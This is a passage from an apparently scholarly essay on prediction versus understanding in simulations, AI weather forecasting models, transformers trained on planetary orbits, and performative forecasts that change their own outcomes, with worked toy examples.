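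Held's own example supports his argument only in part. Frierson and colleagues modelled an idealised planet with a uniform surface, no clouds and very simple radiation, but kept water vapour and the heat it releases when it condenses. They ran the model with three different formulas for convection and got very different bands of tropical rain. The formula must be responsible, because this planet has none of the other complications that separate two comprehensive models. But Held still considers it an open question which aspect of the formula matters, and he reports no case in which anyone used this planet to explain an error in a comprehensive model.

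### Lenhard's practical understanding

The philosopher Johannes Lenhard thinks people can gain something valuable from a simulation without taking it apart like this. His examples in *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2005) come from the physicist Uzi Landman, who simulated materials atom by atom. In 1990 Landman and his co-workers brought a simulated nickel tip close to a sheet of gold. Gold atoms jumped across to the tip, and when the team pulled it away, a gold wire about a nanometre in size formed behind it. The simulation used well-known physical laws, but the result amazed Landman. Experimenters confirmed it some years later with an atomic force microscope.

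In another study, Landman's team simulated a lubricant in a tiny gap between two sliding surfaces. The lubricant's long molecules lined up in layers and behaved more like a soft solid than a liquid, which increased the friction. When the team made the width of the gap oscillate slightly, this disturbed the layers and reduced the friction.

Lenhard calls what the researchers gained a pragmatic understanding. By varying the runs and watching the results, they get a feel for how the model behaves and learn to control it, even though they can't trace how the equations produce the behaviour. The physicist Paul Dirac said that he understood an equation if he could work out the characteristics of its solution without solving it, a remark that Richard Feynman quoted with approval. Lenhard reverses this idea, since the researchers learn the characteristics from experience, by having the computer solve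 the equations again and again.

Humphreys had warned that opacity can reduce people's understanding, because they usually understand a model by breaking it into steps they can accept one at a time. Lenhard answers that simulations do consist of modules, but that scientists judge them by how the whole behaves. He agrees that the kind of insight Dirac described is lost, but points out that medical researchers learn a great deal about treating people from animals whose bodies they only partly understand.

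The lubricant example may contain more insight than Lenhard allows. The researchers saw the molecules form layers, and the remedy that worked broke up those layers. The layering explains the friction, even if nobody could derive that explanation from the laws governing the atoms. The nanowire is a better example of prediction without insight, but there the researchers discovered an effect they did not yet control.

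Beisbart accepts that repeated runs help but gives two reasons why they don't make simulations transparent. First, the runs are slow. On one processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours to simulate a month, so a 400-year run would take more than two years. Second, what people learn from the runs is mostly qualitative. They may come to expect more rain when a certain setting goes up, without knowing how much more.

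### A hundred runs of the tank

Running the tank simulation takes almost no computation, so it shows what practical understanding amounts to when people can do as many runs as they like. Suppose someone who can't do the algebra tries every delay from zero to nine steps with every fraction from 0.1 to 1.0 in increments of 0.1, ignoring the fact that the tank can't go below empty. Of the hundred runs, 40 settle, 59 swing ever more widely, and one (a delay of one step with *a* = 1) repeats the same swing forever.

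Slower gauges need gentler corrections, and with some patience the person could turn this pattern into a numerical rule, which is more than Beisbart would lead one to expect. The rule adds a half to the delay in steps and multiplies the sum by the fraction. Every run with a product below 1.5 settles, and no run with a product above 1.6 does.

The rule also works for delays the person never tried. For a delay of 20 steps, any fraction below 0.073 is safe according to the rule, and the true boundary is 0.077. An engineer could use this rule to adjust real controllers. It is the kind of stable design rule that Lenhard says simulation aims at.

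But the rule is wrong when the gauge has no delay. It then allows any fraction below 3, whereas the true limit is 2. At *a* = 2.5 the level goes to 250, then −125, then 438. The hundred runs don't show this error, because the person never tried a fraction above 1 and all ten runs without a delay settled.

Someone who understood the swings might have predicted the problem. When the gauge is slow, the controller keeps correcting a shortfall that it has already dealt with. When the gauge is instant, the controller can fail only by correcting more than twice the shortfall in one step, which makes the new error larger than the old one. The two failures have different causes, so there was no reason to expect one rule to cover both.

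One more run would have exposed the mistake, so a defender of practical understanding could say that the person merely stopped too early. But the person has to stop somewhere, so they need a reason to try *a* = 2.5 rather than a delay of ten steps, and knowing why the tank swings gives them one.

The hundred runs still taught the person something. Michael Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that pragmatic understanding consists of skills that a person has learned and is responsible for having. By that standard, someone who has worked out the rule and can use it has learned something about the tank. Someone who reruns the program for each new question and forgets the answer has probably learned only how to use the program.

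### The feeling of understanding

Neither of these people can easily tell how much they have learned, because a person can feel that they understand something when they don't. In *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, Kuorikoski (2009) argues that debates about simulation often confuse this feeling with understanding itself, and he wants explicit criteria to replace appeals to the feeling. The person with the numerical rule might well feel sure how a tank with no delay would behave, because the rule had been right a hundred times.

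The psychologist Frank Keil and his co-authors studied this feeling in experiments on everyday objects and other familiar things. According to a popular summary by Global Cognition, participants first rated how well they understood how various items work, on a scale from very vague knowledge to enough for a full working diagram. They then explained some of the items in as much detail as they could, and most found that they had only a rough idea of the mechanism. Keil and his co-authors named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They argued that it comes on top of people's general overconfidence and particularly affects knowledge of complicated causes.

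The illusion may arise because people mistake knowing an object's parts and how to use them for knowing how it works. Simulations seem likely to encourage the same mistake. A regular user knows the names of the variables, which settings to change and what the graphs usually look like, but may have no idea why the graphs look that way.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to argue that scientists, too, may overestimate how deeply they understand what they study. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned that scientists who rely on AI tools may come to believe that they understand more about the world than they do. Both works argue that the danger is plausible for scientists, but neither shows how often it occurs. Keil's results don't settle how strong the illusion is among modellers either, because his participants were explaining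 familiar things, not running simulations.

Asking people to explain themselves is an obvious remedy for the illusion of understanding, but it may be imprecise. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that trying to explain one thing also exposes the illusion about unrelated things. Someone who struggles to explain a zip may therefore become more modest about speedometers without having found any particular gap in their knowledge of them. Likewise, a modeller who becomes more careful after a failed explanation has not necessarily learned where that care is needed.

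Predictions made before a run are more informative. Before each run, a user of the tank program could write down whether the level will settle and roughly how high it will peak. Someone else should choose some of the settings, including some far from those the user has practised on, such as *a* = 2.5 with no delay. If the user keeps getting these predictions wrong, they have become familiar with the program over the hundred runs but don't understand the tank much better.

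## What AI weather forecasting shows about prediction without understanding

People who can't explain a simulation's output can still read its rules and remove them one at a time, as Held recommended, but a learned predictor has no written rules. The atmosphere is a good test case for this difference because meteorologists have forecast it with simulation models for decades and can check any forecast within days. It is also a multi-loop system. For example, sunshine warms the ground, warm air rises and forms clouds, and the clouds shade the ground.

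AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy, while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The reasons for this accuracy have remained unclear, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), whose preprint *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* reports experiments designed to find them.

### How the models work

A learned weather model takes the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and computes the state some hours later. Pangu-Weather, which Bi and colleagues published in 2023, describes each state with about 72 million numbers. They give the temperature, humidity, wind and pressure pattern at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus four quantities at the surface, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. With *x* for this list of numbers, Δt for the time step and *N* for a neural network, the model is

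x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Each run of the network usually advances the forecast by 6 to 24 hours. For a ten-day forecast in 24-hour steps, the program runs the network ten times, using each output as the input to the next run.

The training data come from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a simulation model. Most developers use a European reanalysis called ERA5. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its one-step predictions as close as possible to the reanalysis. Developers don't give the network equations for how air moves, but the simulation model that helped produce its training data contains them.

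Meteorologists had good reason to doubt that this would work. In 1969, Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, studied whether forecasters could predict the weather by finding similar past days and seeing what happened next. A later estimate was that this would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks can do more than look up the nearest match, since they can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to similar storms elsewhere. Even so, Hassanzadeh and colleagues thought that the gap between 10³⁰ years of records and the 40 used to train the networks needed more explanation.

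### Predicting the past

The researchers first trained networks to run backwards. They kept the data and design the same, but gave each network the later state and trained it to produce the earlier one. Physics suggests that recovering the earlier state should be practically impossible.

The difficulty is dissipation, the process by which friction and mixing wear differences away. In a metal bar with uneven temperatures, the differences fade, and the finest ones fade fastest. Someone computing backwards has to make the faded differences grow again, and any error in the measurements grows with them. For a ripple of temperature with wavenumber *k* (the narrower the ripple, the higher the number), an error of relative size ε takes a time of

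ln(1/ε) / (κk²)

to become as large as the ripple itself, where κ measures how easily heat spreads. Halving the width of the ripple cuts this time to a quarter. More precise measurements help little, because ln(1/ε) is only about 37 even when ε is 10⁻¹⁶.

The tank has the same problem. Rearranging its rule gives the earlier level from later ones:

x(t−2) = 100 − (x(t+1) − x(t)) / a

The last three levels for *a* = 0.3 were 94, 94 and 95, rounded to whole numbers. Working backwards from them gives these results.

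| Step | Actual level | Level computed backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 96 | 97 |
| 9 | 108 | 109 |
| 7 | 123 | 130 |
| 5 | 123 | 162 |
| 4 | 111 | 26 |
| 3 | 90 | 281 |
| 2 | 60 | −353 |

The rule is exactly right, and the only errors come from rounding. These errors die out when the rule is run forwards, as the tank settles, but they soon overwhelm the answer when it is run backwards.

The backward networks worked, even though the atmosphere should be far harder to predict backward. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared predicted and actual maps of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, looking at how each place differed from normal for the time of year. Forecasters conventionally call a prediction skilful while the correlation between the predicted and actual differences stays above 0.6. The forward network's predictions were skilful for 9.1 days and the backward network's for 6.5.

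Their explanation is that the backward network was trained only on states that the real atmosphere reaches, and it estimates which of them most plausibly came a day earlier rather than reversing the physics. Predicting the past is still less accurate than predicting the future, which reflects the dissipation visible in the data. In ERA5 this gap was largest in the tropics, where heating and storms make the air's behaviour hardest to reverse, although a simulated climate did not show the same pattern for every variable.

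A video also plays backwards as easily as forwards, so the networks may have learned what weather looks like without learning how it works. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise this possibility but don't accept it outright, because other tests have shown that the networks learn some of the atmosphere's dynamics.

### The missing butterfly effect

The second oddity concerns the growth of small errors. In the simplest kind of chaos, small errors grow at a fixed rate. If they grow tenfold every three days, measuring the weather ten times more accurately always adds three days to the forecast. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors affect the smallest and fastest motions, where they grow quickest, and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time than the one before, and no measurement could extend the forecast past a certain limit. Meteorologists call this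 the real butterfly effect.

Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested for it by starting several forecasts from slightly different states and measuring how fast their winds diverged. In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models, disturbances grew at a modest rate that didn't depend on their size, and they grew in almost the same way in networks trained to predict backward in time.

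An excellent forecasting model can therefore produce a bad answer to a what-if question. Someone who used these networks to estimate the benefit of better measurements might conclude that forecasts could be extended indefinitely. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that scientists' beliefs about the butterfly effect rest heavily on simulations, which have faults of their own.

Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Earlier researchers had mainly used the 24-hour network, with the others filling in the hours between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously on its own, without retraining it. As the steps got shorter, small disturbances grew faster, and the hourly network came close to the behaviour of a physics-based model. But its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the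 24-hour network.

The researchers do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in the hourly network. The network became unstable near the poles, which they left out of the main comparison, and it generated too much variation at the smallest scales. In simulations, small differences between forecasts at first grow fastest where it is raining, but in the network this was not always so. The growth was not just a product of rounding in the hardware, because forecasts that started from identical states stayed identical.

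### Why leaving out detail improves the forecast

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose coarse-graining as the single cause of the unexpected accuracy, the successful backward predictions and the missing butterfly effect. Coarse-graining is the removal of small features, fast changes or whole variables from the training data. ERA5 leaves out most small-scale motion, and a network trained in 24-hour steps gets no data on what happens between steps.

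Nobody has complete data on the atmosphere, so they tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere whose equations they could run exactly. Eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, form a ring and represent large-scale weather. Each has 32 small, fast variables, called *Y*, attached to it. With the settings they chose, a slow variable changes at the rate

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (the sum of its 32 *Y*s)

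The first term links Xᵢ to its neighbours, the second damps it, and the 20 is a constant push. A high Xᵢ also raises its *Y*s, which then lower Xᵢ, so the two scales form a negative feedback loop.

The team trained twelve networks of the same design to minimise the same measure of error. Six predicted forwards in time and six predicted backwards. Half of each group received only the slow variables, and the other half received all the variables. Each network predicted one, five or ten steps of the original calculation at a time, equivalent to 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours of real weather.

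Like the weather models, networks given only the slow variables at the longest time step forecast well, could also predict the past, and lacked the butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at the shortest time step behaved like the equations. Their backward predictions diverged, and small disturbances grew explosively. They were also about seven times less accurate at forecasting the slow variables.

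The difference appears in how long a tiny error in the slow variables takes to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

| System | Time for a tiny error to grow 2.7-fold |
|---|---|
| The original equations | 5 hours |
| Network that saw everything, shortest step | 4 hours |
| Network that saw slow variables only, shortest step | 39 hours |
| Network that saw slow variables only, longest step | 43 hours |

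A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without representing the small motions. It gets most of the benefit of representing them without the errors that grow in them. Physics-based models also use formulas to account for features too small for their grids, such as individual clouds, but people have to write these formulas, which are a leading source of error.

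In the toy atmosphere, taking ten times as many steps barely changed how fast errors grew among networks given only the slow variables. This is some evidence against the explanation that the hourly version of Pangu-Weather did badly simply because it used its own output as input 24 times as often.

A stronger objection is that part of the poor forecasting by the network that saw everything may come from a worse fit rather than from faster-growing errors. It had to predict 264 variables instead of eight, and over a single step of the shortest length its errors were already nearly seven times as large as those of the network that saw only slow variables (0.038 against 0.0056). The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that coarse data removes the butterfly effect, but somewhat weaker evidence that this explains the accuracy.

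They also count against two rival explanations. One was that training to minimise average error makes networks blur their predictions and so lose the butterfly effect. But networks trained this way on full data had a similar butterfly effect, and diffusion models, which blur much less, still lacked it. The other was that the loss comes from the way reanalysis is repeatedly corrected with observations. But Lorenz 96 and PlaSim, a climate simulation the team also used for training, involve no such corrections.

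### Extreme storms

A network's training data may lack relevant events even when they contain enough detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list an inability to forecast unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models and ask whether coarse-graining contributes to it. Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in tropical cyclones stronger than any in the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that physics-based models outperform AI models on record-breaking weather.

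Much of that evidence concerns models that give a single forecast, but newer ones give many possible outcomes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared two of these newer models, FGN and GenCast, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones from 2025. For each storm, they measured how much probability each model had given to the places where the storm went. FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did better on 78%.

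The scores covered only forecasts in which a tracking program could find the storm. This probably didn't give FGN an unfair advantage, since the program found the storm in 79% of FGN's forecasts and 66% of the physics-based ensemble's. FGN was also better at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure.

But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Forecasters planning an evacuation need to know a storm's strength as well as its path.

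The training data may be partly responsible for the weak winds, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. FGN and GenCast had further training on a more realistic record, but their storms' intensities remained close to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues treat this as a sign that the original data still influenced the models, although their comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the further training. Apart from the weak winds, the models reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in a storm, which suggests that they had learned some real physical relationships.

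These results don't contradict the earlier ones on unprecedented storms, because Chalumeau and colleagues included storms of at least hurricane strength, not only those stronger than any in the training data. A model can predict the positions of ordinary hurricanes very well and still fail on unprecedented ones.

Broader comparisons have found similar strengths and weaknesses. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project supported by the World Meteorological Organization that compares forecasts from 11 institutions. In the project's first results, AI models were highly accurate up to ten days ahead but smoothed the weather in physically unrealistic ways. One reason is that training often penalizes a network twice for predicting a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. A blurred forecast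 can therefore score better.

Several weather services now steer a physics-based model towards the AI forecast's large-scale pattern and use the physics to fill in the local detail. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues report that these hybrids benefit from both parts. Combining the models this way doesn't require anyone to explain how the AI part works.

### Planetary orbits without gravity

Researchers can't easily check whether a weather network has found the right laws, because no short formula describes the weather. Planetary orbits are a clearer test because Newton's law of gravity is short and known. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

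The experiment that Posner and colleagues cite comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. The transformer's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

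They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, but this one did poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best matched its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time with a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

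Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had assembled separate rules of thumb. Similarly, they found that networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict moves, as they were trained to do.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. They also varied how many past positions the network received as input.

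The internal values of the network given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly, which resembles Kepler's description of orbits. For the network given two positions, the reverse was true, which is closer to Newton's description. The Kepler-like network made more accurate predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

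This doesn't show that the second network understood gravity. Liu and colleagues looked for quantities they already knew about, and someone studying a system with unknown laws wouldn't know what to look for. They also didn't repeat the test that the earlier network failed. Vafa and colleagues warn that a network may not use a quantity that can be read from its internal values. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

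### What people learned from experiments on the predictors

For years the weather networks produced excellent forecasts, but no one, including the people who built them, learned why the networks worked. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that this is to be expected. Designers can see every weight and training step and still not understand how the network learned, because training is itself a complex process with feedback, in which each change to the weights depends on earlier changes. If they are right, builders of learned predictors face Forrester's problem both in the system they want to forecast and in the training process.

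The eventual explanation came from experiments on the predictors. Researchers reversed the direction of prediction, disturbed the starting state, changed the time step and removed variables from the data. They were asking what-if questions about the network, which another decade of accurate forecasts from the 24-hour network would not have answered. They also ran Lorenz 96 alongside real weather, an approach that resembles Held's hierarchy of models.

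The experiments revealed more about the networks than about the weather. A meteorologist can use them to explain why a network forecasts well nine days ahead, but not why a particular storm turned north. They did show some things about the atmosphere, such as how much of next week's large-scale weather can be predicted without tracking small-scale motions.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan blames link uncertainty, more than opacity, for limiting what people can understand about the world through such models. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. The weather research supports her in one respect, because researchers found a plausible explanation and tested it without tracing a forecast through a network's millions of weights. The weak cyclone winds support her too. If the fault lies in ERA5, researchers would have to compare ERA5 with real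 storms to find it, because even a perfect view of the network's workings wouldn't reveal it.

But evidence of accuracy isn't enough to supply the missing link. Weather networks have been checked against real weather about as thoroughly as any learned predictor, and people still didn't know why they worked. The evidence also has to show what the network's predictions depend on, and whether the real system depends on the same things. Getting that evidence may require examining the network's internal values. Liu and colleagues had to do this to tell that one network encoded ellipses and the other encoded forces, since both predicted the same orbits. People can learn from a network that remains partly opaque, but they need to find out what it represents.

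David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, is more pessimistic and claims that prediction and understanding trade off in such systems. The Transmitter's essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* also says that prediction can come without understanding. It contrasts today's networks with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which predicted the impulse's shape and explained it with four variables. It warns that neuroscientists who couldn't understand the brain may end up with a model of it that they can't understand either.

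In both experiments, the more accurate network resembled the real system less. The hourly version of Pangu-Weather behaved more like the atmosphere than the 24-hour version but forecast it worse, and the network that encoded the force predicted orbits less accurately than the one that encoded ellipses. This does not show a trade-off between accuracy and human understanding, because people do not understand the hourly network any better than the 24-hour one. Both are opaque, but people learned something by comparing them.

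Leaving out detail can help with both prediction and understanding. The 24-hour network forecasts well partly because it leaves out small, fast motions, and scientists often do the same to make a system easier to understand. A meteorologist who knows what the network leaves out can rely on it to forecast next week's large-scale weather, and knows not to use it to estimate how much a better measurement today would improve the forecast.

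## Whether a correct forecast exists when the forecast changes the outcome

People may cancel flights because of a weather forecast, but the forecast does not change the weather, so meteorologists can check it against what happens. Forecasts of epidemics, markets and elections are different, because the people who read them help to produce the outcome. If officials close schools in response to a forecast that infections will soar, infections may fall.

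A performative forecast is one that changes the probability of the outcome it forecasts. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes a promise rather than describing one. A forecast in a sealed envelope is not performative, but once forecasters publish it and people act on it, their actions affect the outcome and therefore the next forecast, creating a feedback loop.

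To be right, a forecaster has to allow for the forecast's own effect. If F is the forecast probability of an outcome Y, a correct forecast satisfies

F = P(Y, given that the forecaster issues F)

Mathematicians call such an F a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same number back. The equation may have no solution, one solution or several. A forecaster who knows exactly how people will respond may therefore have no correct forecast to give, or more than one.

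### The fixed-point argument of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which making a forecast causes it to come true. Perdomo (2025) traces the debate from Morgenstern's thesis onward in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

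Two papers from 1954 showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a public prediction could come true if economic decision-makers believed it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or towards the loser (an underdog effect). Both papers proved that a correct public forecast exists if people's response is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome's probability jump.

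When a forecast is a single probability, a graph is enough to prove that a correct forecast exists if the outcome's probability changes continuously with the forecast. Let g(F) be the probability of the outcome after the forecaster issues F, and draw the diagonal line on which the outcome's probability equals the forecast. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, g is on or above the diagonal at F = 0 and on or below it at F = 1. Since g has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at least once, and any F where they meet is a correct forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts over more than two outcomes.

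Perdomo points out that the proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. The proof also assumes continuity, which is a substantial assumption. In a model of trade under uncertainty, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. Whether a particular system has one depends on how the people in it respond.

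### Two epidemics and a bank run

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes an epidemic that has no correct forecast. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 1/2, and many infections happen only if they don't impose it, in which case they are certain. If the forecaster says 0.8, officials act and the true probability is 0, whereas if the forecaster says 0.3, officials do nothing and the true probability is 1. Every number from 0 to 1 is wrong for one of these two reasons, even if the forecaster knows everything about the disease and the officials.

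The problem arises because the officials' response jumps at 1/2. Suppose instead that officials hesitate near the threshold, so that their probability of acting rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55. A forecast of 0.5 is then correct, because officials act half the time and infections spread the other half. A real committee may well hesitate like this, but many institutions use fixed cut-offs. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a threshold.

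In a second epidemic, officials do nothing and people decide for themselves how careful to be. The higher the forecast probability of many infections, F, the more people stay at home, and the true probability is 0.9 − 0.6F. A forecast is correct when it equals the true probability, so F = 0.9 − 0.6F, and the only correct forecast is 0.5625. A forecaster who ignored the public's response would forecast 0.9, and the true probability would then be 0.36.

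Only one forecast is correct here because people's response to a change in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by less than that change. Raising F by 0.1 moves the probability by only 0.06. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that exactly one correct forecast exists whenever every change in the forecast produces a change in the probability that is smaller by at least some fixed proportion.

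A bank run can have two correct forecasts. Suppose that if the published probability of a run is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 0.05. If the published probability is 0.3 or higher, enough depositors rush to withdraw their money that the true probability is 0.98. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.98 are then both correct, and any other forecast is wrong.

The depositors' response also jumps, but upwards. The officials' response jumps down from 1 to 0, so it crosses the diagonal without touching it. A response that never falls as the forecast rises can't cross from above to below in this way, so it always has at least one correct forecast, even if it jumps.

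### Retraining, stability and optimality

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem after *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a general mathematical form. In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to borrowers its model rates as risky, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default. To the bank's engineers, the world seems to have changed since they trained the model. The usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data, and the paper analyzes where repeated retraining leads.

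To retrain a single forecast, a forecaster replaces the old number with the frequency of the outcome that followed it. Suppose the forecaster does this every season, across enough towns or banks that the frequency matches the outcome's probability.

| Season | Epidemic, officials with a threshold | Epidemic, gradual caution | Bank run, first forecast 0.2 | Bank run, first forecast 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
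| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use produces the same model. For a single probability scored by squared error, a forecast is stable exactly when it is correct. They proved that retraining converges on a unique stable model if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model. For a single forecast, this means that any change in the forecast must change the probability of the outcome by a smaller amount. The cautious public responds this way, so each season's error is 60% as large as the previous season's and has the opposite sign.

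With the threshold, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. It also fails with the hesitating officials, even though 0.5 is correct for them. Near 0.5, any change in the forecast changes the outcome ten times as much, so a forecast of 0.51 produces a frequency of 0.4, and retraining then produces 1 and then 0. Like the tank's controller, the forecaster overcorrects and never settles.

The paper's other central idea is performative optimality. A model is performatively optimal if its average error, measured on the data that result from its own use, is lower than any other model's error measured in the same way. This sounds like another name for being correct, but it isn't. In the epidemic with the cautious public, the average squared error of a forecast F is

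F² + (0.9 − 0.6F)(1 − 2F) = 2.2F² − 2.4F + 0.9

which is smallest at about F = 0.545, not 0.5625. The true probability is then about 0.573. The forecast is wrong by almost three percentage points but scores slightly better than the correct one. A lower forecast makes people a little less careful, which makes the epidemic a little more certain and therefore easier to predict.

When a forecast is self-fulfilling, an exaggerated forecast can score better than a correct one. With one choice of settings, an example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper amounts to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2F, where F is the forecast probability of heads. The correct forecast is 0.75. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.83, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost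 never a correct one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be much less accurate than an optimal one. Perdomo constructed an extreme case in which a forecast of F makes the outcome's probability F + 0.01 if F is at most 0.5, and F − 0.01 if F is higher. No single number is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number barely above it will be right on average, since the outcome happens about half the time. This forecast gives almost no information about what will happen and is about as inaccurate as possible. Forecasting 0 would be far more accurate, because the outcome would then happen only 1% of the time.

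Perdomo's main result is that forecasters can always efficiently find randomised forecasts that are right on average in this way, even if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change people's response. In the epidemic that had no correct forecast, the forecaster could say 0.50 half the time and 0.51 otherwise, and infections would spread half the time. If the forecasts were rounded to the nearest tenth, they would look perfect. But infections would spread after every forecast of 0.50 and never after 0.51, so anyone who knew the officials' rule could predict every outcome from the forecast. The result answers Morgenstern only if being right on average is enough.

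According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), the main practical difference between stability and optimality is how people can check for them. Developers can test whether a model is stable by retraining it once and seeing if it changes. To establish that it is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other possible model, each judged on the data that its own use would produce. Stability is therefore usually the easier goal, even though optimality gives lower error. Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that the basic theory assumes people have no memory and react to each model as if it were the first. A real public that had lived through several false alarms might ignore the next warning, and 0.5625 would then no longer be correct.

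### Conditional forecasts

Boeken and colleagues propose that officials ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of many infections under each available action, instead of a single overall probability. In their epidemic example, this probability is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Officials choose distancing, few infections follow, and the forecast is correct. The forecaster no longer has to predict what the officials will do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same approach when it forecasts temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

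The officials' task changes as well. They now have to list the actions open to them, ask what would happen under each, and decide which outcome they want, rather than ask only whether there will be many infections. If they ask only about full distancing and no distancing, they won't find out that mass testing would have worked. They also need a predictor that can answer such questions. If officials have always imposed distancing whenever the forecast was high, a predictor trained on that history has no examples in which the forecast was high and they did nothing.

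Conditional forecasts solve the problem only if the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone. Suppose officials take no action, but people read that infections are certain without distancing and stay at home anyway. The forecast for "no distancing" then makes itself wrong, just as the original forecast did. The forecaster could add people's own caution to the conditions, but would have to do the same for every other way in which the forecast affects the outcome. Boeken and colleagues proved that forecasters who know only which things affect which others can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only when no such way is left out.

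A similar problem arises when a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose officials see hospital reports that the forecaster doesn't. After a low forecast they impose distancing only if the reports are alarming, but after a high forecast they impose it in ordinary weeks too. If distancing sometimes fails in the worst weeks, how often infections follow distancing depends again on the forecast.

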